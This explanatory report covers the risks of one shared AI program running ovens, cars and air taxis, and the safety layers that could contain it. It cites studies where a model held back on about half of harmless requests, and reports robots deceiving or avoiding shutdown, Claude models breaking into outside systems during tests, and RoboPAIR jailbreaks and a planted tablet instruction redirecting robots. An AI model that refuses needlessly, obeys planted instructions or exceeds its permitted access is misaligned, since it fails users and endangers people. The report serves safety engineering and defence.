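| A stolen signing key | All that trust the key | When the thief chooses |
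| A misleading input | All whose sensors receive it | Wherever and whenever it appears |

Identical weights alone don't make machines fail on the same day. If the program running an oven mistakes plastic trays for ceramic dishes, households will discover this one at a time, and the failures will appear at a steady rate. A flaw in the weights causes many failures at once only if many machines encounter the same situation at the same time, such as the first snow of winter. Cars and air taxis might both encounter that snow, but ovens would be unaffected.

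A flaw in the base model can also affect machines that run different weights derived from it, because further training does not necessarily remove the flaw. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse". Agents built on the same base model can fail on the same input, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable.

A signing key is a secret number that a manufacturer uses to mark its updates as genuine. Machines check for this mark before they install an update, which keeps out software from anyone else. But a thief who steals the key can mark other software as genuine, and the machines will accept it.

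Attackers can also manipulate the software's input without changing the software itself. Bloomfield and Rushby describe research in which slight changes to a picture, sometimes invisible to people, made an image classifier give a badly wrong answer. Small stickers on traffic signs can have this effect, and some patterns mislead many classifiers, so using a different network may not prevent the error. If ovens and cars share a program, an attacker could find such a pattern using a cheap oven and then try it on cars. Attackers could exploit spoken or written instructions in a similar way.

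### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers running its Falcon security software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many organisations with critical services used Falcon, so the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare and government agencies, as TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports. A fault in a shared program can therefore cause widespread disruption even if the program runs on only a small share of machines.

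CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a missing value. Falcon compared activity on each computer with rules that CrowdStrike sent out in small files. A new type of rule, introduced that February, had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first rules all accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. In July, a new rule required a specific value in that field. The software read past the end of its list, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was written as if the software supplied 21 values.

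CrowdStrike treated these files as configuration data, not code. New versions of Falcon went through Microsoft's certification tests, but the files could go out much faster, and the company did not release them in stages. A file of weights is also data, so a manufacturer could easily likewise send out new weights with fewer checks than new code, although the weights can change a machine's behaviour far more.

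Repairs were slow because staff had to fix each computer by hand unless they could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the Windows installations were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Computers with Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Organisations with a mixture of systems therefore still had some working computers.

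### Robotaxis that stopped together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in traffic across Wuhan. Police said more than 100 had stopped and blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some people were in the cars for nearly two hours.

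Police said that nobody was hurt. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), later reported several rear-end collisions. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk" response of stopping where they were. If that account is right, each car did what its designers intended, and the danger came from where the cars stopped and how many stopped together. The emergency buttons did not bring help, and traffic police had to free passengers.

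Baidu's service resumed in parts of Wuhan in August, after about four months, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). By then, Chinese officials had drafted a mandatory standard requiring driverless cars to handle a lost connection by themselves.

A power cut caused a similar stoppage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire put traffic lights out across about a third of the city. Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* reports that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the area. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that a spike in these requests delayed the answers and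 added to the congestion. Asking for confirmation probably works well when one traffic light is broken, but it worked badly when hundreds of cars needed the same few people.

Neither stoppage shows that shared weights were at fault. The Wuhan cars shared a network connection and a rule for what to do if they lost it. The Waymo cars shared a rule for asking for help and a team to answer their requests. Cars with different weights could still have both problems.

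### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. A manufacturer might try to protect itself by buying models from several suppliers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with a formal account of monoculture in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user but leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would, because the shared rule's errors are correlated.

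Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on a harder set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to use two good models to check each other.

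*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data as one reason. But forecasting errors tend to be correlated anyway, because everyone is surprised by the same events. Two forecasters who gave every question a 50% chance would have a correlation of 1 even if they used none of the same information.

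*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a similar objection to the whole field. If two students both fail the hardest question in an exam, nobody concludes that one copied from the other. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement between language models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, so the method can hide a real monoculture. The researchers could not tell whether the models agreed because the questions were hard or because they shared a blind spot.

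The explanation matters less for a machine's safety than the result. If a car's main network and its backup both miss a pedestrian in fog, the backup has not helped, whether the cause was similar training data or thick fog. The explanation does affect the remedy. Different training data might fix a weakness the networks share, while fog may require a different sensor, such as radar. These studies tested language models on written questions, so their percentages can't be applied to networks that steer cars.

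### Can independently written programs protect each other?

Engineers hoped for such protection long before neural networks. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the machine follows the majority. If three programs each fail independently in one of every 10,000 cases, at least two will fail in the same case only about three times in 100 million.

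In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss their work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. The programs then ran on a million random cases.

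Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The students had made some of the same subtle mistakes in geometry. For example, several checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line.

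Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, and they concluded only that the benefit of using several versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that several versions are useless. Hatton (1997) reanalysed their data in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* and argued that several versions can be worthwhile even when their failures are correlated.

A recent repeat of the experiment supports both sides. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing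 a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped because it removed mistakes that only one program in a group made. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. If the programs had failed independently, however, a group of three would have failed less than once on average. The groups failed more often than that because voting did not remove mistakes that two programs had in common.

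Nobody can safely assume a larger benefit without evidence. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates aircraft need. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but still think that different components usually make a system more reliable. They would count a second perception network as a useful extra defence, but would not multiply the two networks' failure rates together.

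Checking two programs against each other is easiest in machines that can safely stop. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. An oven could switch off in the same way. An air taxi has to keep flying, so it needs some way to decide which program is right.

A manufacturer can also run one program on half its fleet and a different program on the other half. If each program has the same small chance of a total failure, no single machine becomes safer, and the average number of machines that fail stays the same. A total failure of one program or the other becomes twice as likely, but each such failure stops only half the fleet, so hospitals, roads and repair workshops are more likely to cope.

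### The case for sharing one program

Sharing a program has a large advantage that these calculations leave out. When engineers find a fault in one machine, they can correct it in all the others, whereas human drivers learn almost nothing from another driver's mistake. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes another recall, which followed an incident with a single car on a flooded road.

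Suppose every new program contains 20 hidden faults, and each fault causes one accident before engineers correct it. Ten manufacturers with separate programs would have 200 accidents in total, while ten sharing one program would have 20. The shared program might well contain more faults because it has more jobs to do, but it would still cause fewer accidents if it had fewer than 200 faults. The manufacturers could also pool their money for testing, and outside researchers would have one program to examine instead of ten.

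The calculation assumes there is time to correct a fault between the first accident and the second. That is realistic for a rare mistake about plastic trays, but not for an update that crashes every machine overnight or an attack on all of them at once. Sharing a program therefore probably reduces the number of ordinary accidents but makes the worst accident larger.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, describes a similar trade-off. It warns that one weakness could disrupt a great many AI agents within a short time. But it also calls fast patching an underappreciated benefit, because hidden faults have less time to build up when companies rebuild much of their software every few months. Aircraft would benefit less, because new weights need approval before they can be used in flight.

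### Staged updates and separate credentials

A manufacturer can keep much of the advantage and limit the damage by releasing each update in stages. It might send new weights to 100 cars, then 1,000, and so on up to the whole fleet of a million, checking for problems at each stage. An update that stops every car that receives it would then stop only the first 100. CrowdStrike adopted this method after its outage and gave customers more control over when and where they install new files.

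Staging is less effective against rare faults. If an update causes a failure in one car in 10,000 during the waiting period, the first 100 cars have only a 1% chance of revealing it. The manufacturer would need about 30,000 cars to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Staging also misses faults that appear only in a particular season. New weights that can't recognise snow could pass every stage in June and fail across the whole fleet in December.

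Each kind of machine needs its own rollout stages, because a trouble-free week in ovens is no evidence that an update is safe in cars. Every machine should also keep the previous version and be able to return to it without a connection, or technicians may have to visit each one. If attackers are already using a flaw, most of the fleet stays exposed while the update is held back, so the manufacturer has to weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of delay.

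Separate credentials limit what a thief can do. If one key signs the updates for ovens, cars and air taxis, whoever steals it can sign updates for all three. If each kind of machine has its own key, one stolen from the oven division won't work on cars or aircraft. The manufacturer can also require two people from different departments to sign an update, and give each machine its own password for the cloud service, so that a password extracted from one oven won't work on another. The keys also have to be stored separately, because a thief who breaks into a shared vault can take them all.

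## What new hazards does a general program bring?

A thief needs a signing key to change a machine's software. But if the machine follows instructions in ordinary language, its owner can cause harm without changing the software, just by asking for the wrong thing.

Engineers can list everything an oven's thermostat might do wrong, which they can't do for a general program. The thermostat only reads one temperature and turns the heat on or off, so it might heat when it shouldn't, fail to heat when it should, or switch too late. A thermal cut-out protects against the worst of these failures.

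In hazard analysis, engineers usually list each function of a machine, ask what would happen if the machine performed it too much, too little, too late or when nobody wanted it, and rate the harm. This works only if each function is definite. If the shared program runs a household robot, its function is roughly "do what the user asks", so the harm depends on the request.

If a home contains 200 objects that the robot can lift, there are 39,800 ways to put one of them in or on another. Most are harmless, but putting a phone in a bowl of water could ruin the phone. The list gets much longer if it has to include who is in the room and what happened earlier. For example, a pan that was safe to hand to somebody ten minutes ago may have been on the stove since. The robot can cause such harm even when it grasps, carries and releases objects exactly as its makers intended. They could restrict it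 to 50 approved tasks and analyse each one, but then it would no longer be a general robot.

### Context, misalignment and attackers

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides the hazards of these robots into three groups: contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. Its running example is a home robot that cooks, cleans and does repairs.

With a *contextual hazard*, safety depends on the wider situation as well as on the robot's own movements. Part of that safety is *physical safety*, which engineers can define as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of dangerous states, for example all those in which a moving knife is within ten centimetres of a hand. A computer can calculate the distance between the knife and the hand, and mathematical methods can sometimes guarantee that a controller keeps them far enough apart.

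*Semantic safety* depends on what things are and what people do with them. A robot should not leave a blanket on a space heater, serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, or give a whole blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it. The robot makes the same movement whether it serves the blueberry to an adult or a baby, so measuring distances and forces doesn't reveal the danger. The harm may also be delayed, as when the blanket catches fire long after the robot has left the room. Sinha and colleagues think it infeasible to list all such rules. They also see no sharp line between physical and semantic safety, because a semantic mistake can cause physical injury.

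*Misalignment* covers behaviour that goes against people's values even though the user meant well. The fault can lie in the robot's plan, in its movements, or in a mismatch between them. A robot might correctly plan to pick up a bag of crisps and then crush it. Sinha and colleagues also include rude gestures, deception such as sweeping rubbish under a rug, and attempts to gain resources or avoid shutdown to help with a task. Their evidence for deception comes from experiments with AI systems that have no bodies, and their robot examples are hypothetical.

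*Adversarial actors* are people who misuse a robot's normal abilities or attack its software, sensors or training data.

The taxonomy is a useful checklist, but its groups overlap. A robot that mixes bleach with ammonia while cleaning a kitchen has both missed a contextual hazard and failed to do what its user wanted. The taxonomy also gives no frequencies or severities, so engineers can't derive an integrity level from it.

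### When is a situation outside the training data?

Engineers often protect a learned component by having it detect unfamiliar inputs and hand over to a simpler system. This works best if they know what data the component was trained on. If a runway detector was trained only on daylight pictures, a picture taken at night is clearly unfamiliar.

Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean for something to lie outside the training data of a robot model built on internet-trained networks. Even if the robot's makers could see all of the data, a situation might be familiar in one way and new in another. For example, the internet has plenty of pictures of babies and blueberries, and plenty of warnings about choking, but the robot's own training might not include any recordings of a robot keeping a blueberry from a baby.

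One standard check is to train several networks and see whether they disagree, but this takes too much computation for models of this size. Sinha and colleagues suggest lighter methods such as *conformal prediction*. Engineers measure the model's errors on examples with known answers to work out how many possible answers it must give to include the right one, say, 95% of the time. The 95% figure holds only if new situations resemble those examples, so examples from kitchens would not support it for an aircraft above a landing pad.

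Engineers can partly avoid the question by comparing a situation with the machine's usage profile instead of the training data, but the problem remains in practice. Google DeepMind (2026) lists a limited ability to generalise to out-of-distribution tasks as a known limitation of its Gemini Robotics On-Device model.

### Do models know what is dangerous?

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* with a collection of questions called ASIMOV. They created dangerous scenes without staging them, starting with ordinary pictures from robots and head-mounted cameras. One AI model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another edited it into the picture. The first model then wrote instructions for a robot in that scene, and people judged whether each instruction was undesirable. Other questions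 came from hospital reports of injuries.

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements 83.6% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. That model is now old, but the questions still show how much the right answer depends on the machine's job. For example, an instruction to cut off a table leg with a chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the dining table.

A harder version followed within months. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that three leading models identified the most likely injury in written scenes 92.3% of the time on average. The models did worse on questions involving an action, with top models scoring only 74% on how an action would change the risk and 66% on how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards. They also recognised dangers less reliably in videos than in text.

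Newer models still have trouble turning a correct judgement into a suitable response. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,092 tasks based on single pictures and 540 based on short sequences, all showing AI-generated scenes of robots at work. The model had to choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse, then name the danger and propose the next step. In the sequences, it could also choose to correct a failure or call a person.

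Claude Opus 5.5 did best. On single pictures, it chose the right kind of response in 72.6% of cases, also named the danger correctly in 69.6%, and got everything right in 56.1%. Many of its mistakes were overcautious. It never approved a harmful request, but it held back on 49.2% of the harmless ones. That is safe in a narrow sense, but if a robot hesitates over half of harmless requests, its owners may look for ways to switch off its caution.

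The test included Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied, the model trained on both household robot tasks and driving. On single pictures, it approved 25.2% of harmful requests. In the sequences, it never asked a question or added a precaution where one was needed. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, approved 18.0% of harmful requests on the same pictures, so the mixture of household and driving data is probably not the main reason for MiMo-Embodied's failures.

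A new version of a model can also be less safe than the old one. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports a safety score of 81.4% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting and 54.5% for GPT-5.1, although OpenAI disclosed similar safety training for both. The reasoning setting may explain part of the difference. Even so, a manufacturer that switches to a newer base model can't assume that its machines will stay as safe.

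### Do models act safely?

Those tests used answers on a screen, whereas *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models controlling robot arms. The test, called RoboRisk, had 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some instructions were harmful from the start, such as putting a phone in water. Others became dangerous during the task, as when a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to put a dumbbell in it. The researchers counted a run as harmful if the robot did damage or could have, for instance by carrying a knife over somebody's hand.

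| Model | Harmful runs in simulation | Harmful runs on the real arm, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 |

These results are for the models without the safeguard that the researchers later tested. Each model attempted each real task only once, so two harmful runs out of 13 are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 45%. Part of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unsteady movement rather than poor judgement. GPT-6 Luna moved the real arm so unpredictably in early trials that the researchers left it out.

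The tasks were also designed to be dangerous, so the rates don't apply to ordinary housework. If one household task in 1,000 resembled them, GPT-6 Astra's rate of 11.2% would mean about one harmful run in 9,000 tasks. A robot that did 50 tasks a day would have a harmful run roughly every six months, which is far too often if even a small share of these runs cause serious injuries.

Claude Opus 5.5 never approved a harmful request in the written test, but when controlling a real robot arm it dropped a phone into a bowl of water. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it is a good reason not to accept written answers as evidence of safe behaviour.

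Training can make a robot more skilful without making it more careful. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe and dangerous scenes that require the same movements. Further training on the safe tasks alone could make a model better at handling objects, and so better at carrying out the dangerous tasks, without teaching it to refuse them.

A general program may also choose the right response to a hazard too late for it to help. *HomeLoop* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 was the best agent at dealing with simulated hazards when the simulation paused until it responded. When the hazards kept spreading, it did worse on average than a policy that followed fixed rules. GPT-4 is old, but speed is still a problem. Zhu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA report that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at robot tasks much more often than π0.5, a specialised robot model, but took about 285 times as long for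 each call.

### Using one machine's habits in another

A program that runs several kinds of machine can respond to one kind in a way that would be correct for another, a mistake that a specialised program can't make.

| Situation | Oven | Car | Air taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera goes blind | Turn off the heat | Slow down and stop away from traffic | Keep flying with other sensors |
| A person comes close | Carry on cooking | Brake | Break off the landing and climb |
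| An instruction is unclear | Wait for an answer | Keep driving safely and ask | Ask, but land before the battery runs low |

A shared program would probably have far more training data from machines that can safely stop than from aircraft, so it might learn to stop whenever it is in doubt, even in flight. The right behavior also differs among robots on the ground. Sermanet and colleagues note that a factory might want its robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need robots that work near people.

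Some models rely on a short text prompt to identify the machine they control. A wrong prompt could therefore trigger behaviour suited to a different machine, and so could a correct prompt that has too little influence on the output. Even rare errors of this kind could exceed the safety limit for aircraft. Suppose an air taxi meets a doubtful situation once in ten flight hours, the program responds as if it were in a car in one of every 100,000 such situations, and each of these errors causes a fatal crash. The program would respond correctly in 99.999% of doubtful situations and still cause one crash per million flight hours, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

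The closest evidence on this kind of confusion comes from Jindal and colleagues. They told AI models a robot's limits, for example that it could lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of tasks. The two models with a published breakdown most often broke rules about the shape and type of gripper. In one task, the robot had a simple clamp that could not hold unbalanced objects, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave unsafe answers about where to grip.

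The models had an accurate description of the robot but failed to apply it, and the same failure would have to occur for the air taxi hazard to arise. But some of the errors may come from misjudging an object's weight or balance, and none of the tasks involved a vehicle. The problem may also be fairly easy to reduce. After further training that included only 200 examples of this kind, one of Google's robot models broke the limits less often than any of the leading models.

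Models can also behave differently in simulation and in reality. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined simulated tasks near people. On the real robot arm, neither they nor Claude Opus 5.5 nor Gemini 4 Argon managed to move a cleaver around a hand or pass someone a small knife, and in many attempts they never started. Caution with knives is reasonable, but if a program hesitated only near real people, its simulated landings would be a poor guide to its real ones. In September 2026, Anthropic described a software case of the opposite mistake, in which Claude models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

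### Harmful instructions

Users can only set a temperature on a thermostat, but they can ask a robot that understands language for anything. Sinha and colleagues describe misuse ranging from idle tests of what the robot will agree to do to deliberate attempts to injure someone. Each new skill increases what an attacker could get the robot to do.

Safety training does not reliably prevent this. Sermanet and colleagues describe an experiment called RoboPAIR, in which an attacker repeatedly probed the model controlling a robot until it produced a harmful action. The attacks succeeded every time against models for a self-driving car, a wheeled robot and a four-legged robot. A harmful instruction can also sound innocent. If someone tells a robot to deliver the cake on its back, but the cake is actually a bomb, no rule about instructions will help unless the robot can sense what it is carrying.

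A harmful instruction may come from a machine's surroundings rather than its user. In one RoboRisk task, text on a tablet screen told the robot to put a knife in a person's hand, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked up the knife instead of the ketchup its user had asked for. No other attack of this kind worked, except on the two weakest models. That is encouraging, but there were only 14 such tasks, and a determined attacker could try thousands of messages.

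Sermanet and colleagues also told Gemini 1.5 Pro to treat good as bad and bad as good. Its agreement with human judgements fell from 83.6% to 33.6%, which is worse than guessing. When the model checked instructions against a long list of written safety rules, the same reversal lowered agreement only from 87.7% to 80.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the researchers asked a less ambiguous question in the tests that used them. Two machines with identical weights can still behave very differently if their makers give them different standing instructions, so a test result applies only to that combination of weights and instructions.

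In a home, a general program can cause harm even when nobody intends it. *PromptShield Home* (2026) tests home-control agents with 19 recorded scenes, seven of which contain speech that isn't addressed to the agent. The agent has to tell a command from someone talking to themselves, and a fall from a yoga pose. An ordinary thermostat can't make these mistakes because it doesn't respond to speech.

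### Dangers that a simple controller cannot recognise

The thermostat's short list of faults doesn't include heating the plastic tray. It will do so every time because it can't detect the tray, while a program with a camera and broad knowledge might recognise nine trays out of ten. Most accidents at home don't involve a faulty machine. Jindal and colleagues cite nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. Typically, more than half of such deaths happen at home, where the main causes include falls, poisoning and choking. One of their test scenes describes a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. A robot that understands the scene can warn the grandmother, which a robot that only avoids collisions would not do.

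Companies have begun to use this ability. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes such a feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer test of whether a model refuses tasks that break a robot's limits, stops the robot in an emergency, keeps it from attempting things it probably can't do, and asks people for help.

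A general program can make a machine safer overall even though it adds hazards. Suppose unsuitable dishes start 1,000 oven fires a year. If the program prevented 900 of these and caused 50 others by turning on the heat at the wrong time, there would be 850 fewer fires a year.

The balance of benefit and risk depends on what the manufacturer lets the program do. If the program can only turn a cooker off, its mistakes will ruin some meals but start no fires, and the manufacturer gets most of the benefit at little risk. In a car, a program that can only brake would prevent some collisions but cause some rear-end ones. An air taxi has no command that is harmless in every phase of flight, so recognising a danger helps only if the program or the pilot then chooses the right response.

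## Can a separate safety layer in each machine prevent harm?

A program that can only turn a cooker off can do little damage, but a manufacturer that wants the program to cook, drive or fly has to let it do much more. The manufacturer can limit the harm by adding a *safety layer*, a separate and simpler mechanism that can overrule the program. It would develop this layer to the integrity level the machine requires. If the layer reliably kept the machine out of danger, nobody would have to trust the shared program or show that its training covered every picture a camera might take.

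### The Simplex design

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Lui Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but has been proved correct, while the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The fast program runs first, in a compartment where it can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any. A short, verified routine then checks that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

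It is much harder to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to let the machine carry out a doubtful command as long as it could still recover afterwards. In this arrangement, called *Simplex*, a complex controller proposes a command, and a monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after carrying it out. A switching rule then checks whether that state is one from which a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe. If it is, the machine carries out the command, even if it is a poor one. If not, the backup takes over.

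The switch to the backup has to happen before the danger is obvious. If a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 77 metres to brake and is 60 metres from a wall, the backup can no longer prevent a crash.

Aircraft already use this idea. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle. Sha also describes a flight guidance system, certified only to level C because of its complexity, that sends commands to a level A autopilot. An air taxi would work in much the same way if the shared program chose the route and conventional software did the flying.

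The complex controller needs no proof of correctness, but *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) explains that engineers must verify both the backup and the switching logic. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the backup, and that the backup must always run on time. If the shared program and the safety layer ran on the same chip, for example, engineers would have to show that the program could never use up the layer's memory or computing time. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that physical faults can change how a machine moves, so the original backup may no longer work. For example, a backup designed for good brakes may start braking too late when the brakes are worn.

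### Doer and checker in cars, run-time assurance in aircraft

The car industry has a similar arrangement called *doer and checker*. The doer plans the car's path, and the checker blocks any plan that breaks a safety limit. Some designs add a fallback that takes over and stops the car.

ISO 26262 makes a separate safety layer attractive because it lets engineers divide a safety requirement between independent parts. If the safety layer meets ASIL D, the standard's strictest level, the AI program it checks may need only ordinary quality management, provided that the program cannot disable the layer and no single fault can make both fail. The carmaker would then not have to develop the entire neural network to the level required by its most critical task.

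NVIDIA describes a design of this general kind in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an AI system that handles the whole driving task runs alongside a "classical safety stack". On NVIDIA's current platform, the AI system runs a vision-language-action model called Alpamayo, and the safety stack has its own safety-certified perception and planning. The description covers how the software is organised, but not how many crashes the safety stack prevents.

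In aviation, the same approach is called *run-time assurance*. ASTM International first published a standard for it, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft more generally. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. When engineers cannot show in advance that a complex function's design is sound, they limit what the function can do in flight. The safety layer must still meet the level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, which would be level A for the landing of an air taxi.

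The standard is voluntary, so an air taxi company would have to persuade the aviation authority to accept this approach. That could be difficult in Europe because EASA is cautious about learned components in critical functions.

Engineers also have to decide where the untrusted program ends. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that the monitor needs trusted inputs and a higher level of assurance than the function it monitors. If the monitor relied on images the shared program had processed, engineers would have to develop that processing to the monitor's level of assurance too, and would have to verify part of the shared program after all.

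### How fast may the car go?

Suppose the car is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*. The safety layer needs a time *t* to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes, and the car then slows at a constant rate *a*. It covers *vt* before the brakes act and *v*²/2*a* while braking, so it stops in time if

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

Solving for the speed gives

*v* ≤ √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

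With half a second of delay, braking at 5 metres per second squared and 50 metres of free road, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. If fog reduces the sensors' range to 20 metres, the limit falls to 43 km/h. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the limit with 50 metres of free road is 34 km/h. The formula is simple enough to verify thoroughly, but it gives the right answer only if the layer has the correct distance and an accurate estimate of the road's grip.

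A layer that did nothing until the car reached this limit would then have to brake hard. A *control barrier function* makes the intervention more gradual. Engineers choose a function *h* that is zero or positive when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. For the car, *h* can be the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

*h* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/2*a*

The layer then allows only commands that satisfy the control barrier condition, which Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) use for robot arms in *Intervention-Robust VLA*:

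d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*. The condition lets the machine reduce its safety margin, but only more slowly as the margin shrinks. If the machine starts in a safe state and the condition always holds, *h* never becomes negative.

Suppose engineers set α(*h*) to *h* per second, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. With 100 metres of free road, the layer allows any acceleration an ordinary car can manage. At 70 metres, the car may keep its speed but not accelerate. If it is still at that speed with 60 metres left, it must brake at 2.2 metres per second squared or more, and with 50 metres left, at 4.4 or more. At each moment, the layer runs a small calculation to find the permitted command closest to the one the program proposed, so the program keeps as much control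 as is safe.

### The same idea in three machines

| | Oven | Car | Air taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | Thermal cut-out | Braking envelope | Flight-envelope protection and a landing procedure |
| What it must sense | Temperature | Speed, free distance, road grip, position in the lane | Tilt, airspeed, height, position, wind, battery charge, free landing pads |
| Backup | Disconnect the heating element | Brake while steering within the lane | Fly to a landing pad and land |

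The oven's layer can be an *interlock*, a physical device that prevents a dangerous state whatever the software commands. A thermal cut-out may be just a strip of two metals that bends as it heats up and opens the circuit. A microwave oven has switches that cut the power when someone opens the door. These devices have no software, so a bad update or a stolen signing key can't affect them. The Therac-25 lacked many such protections.

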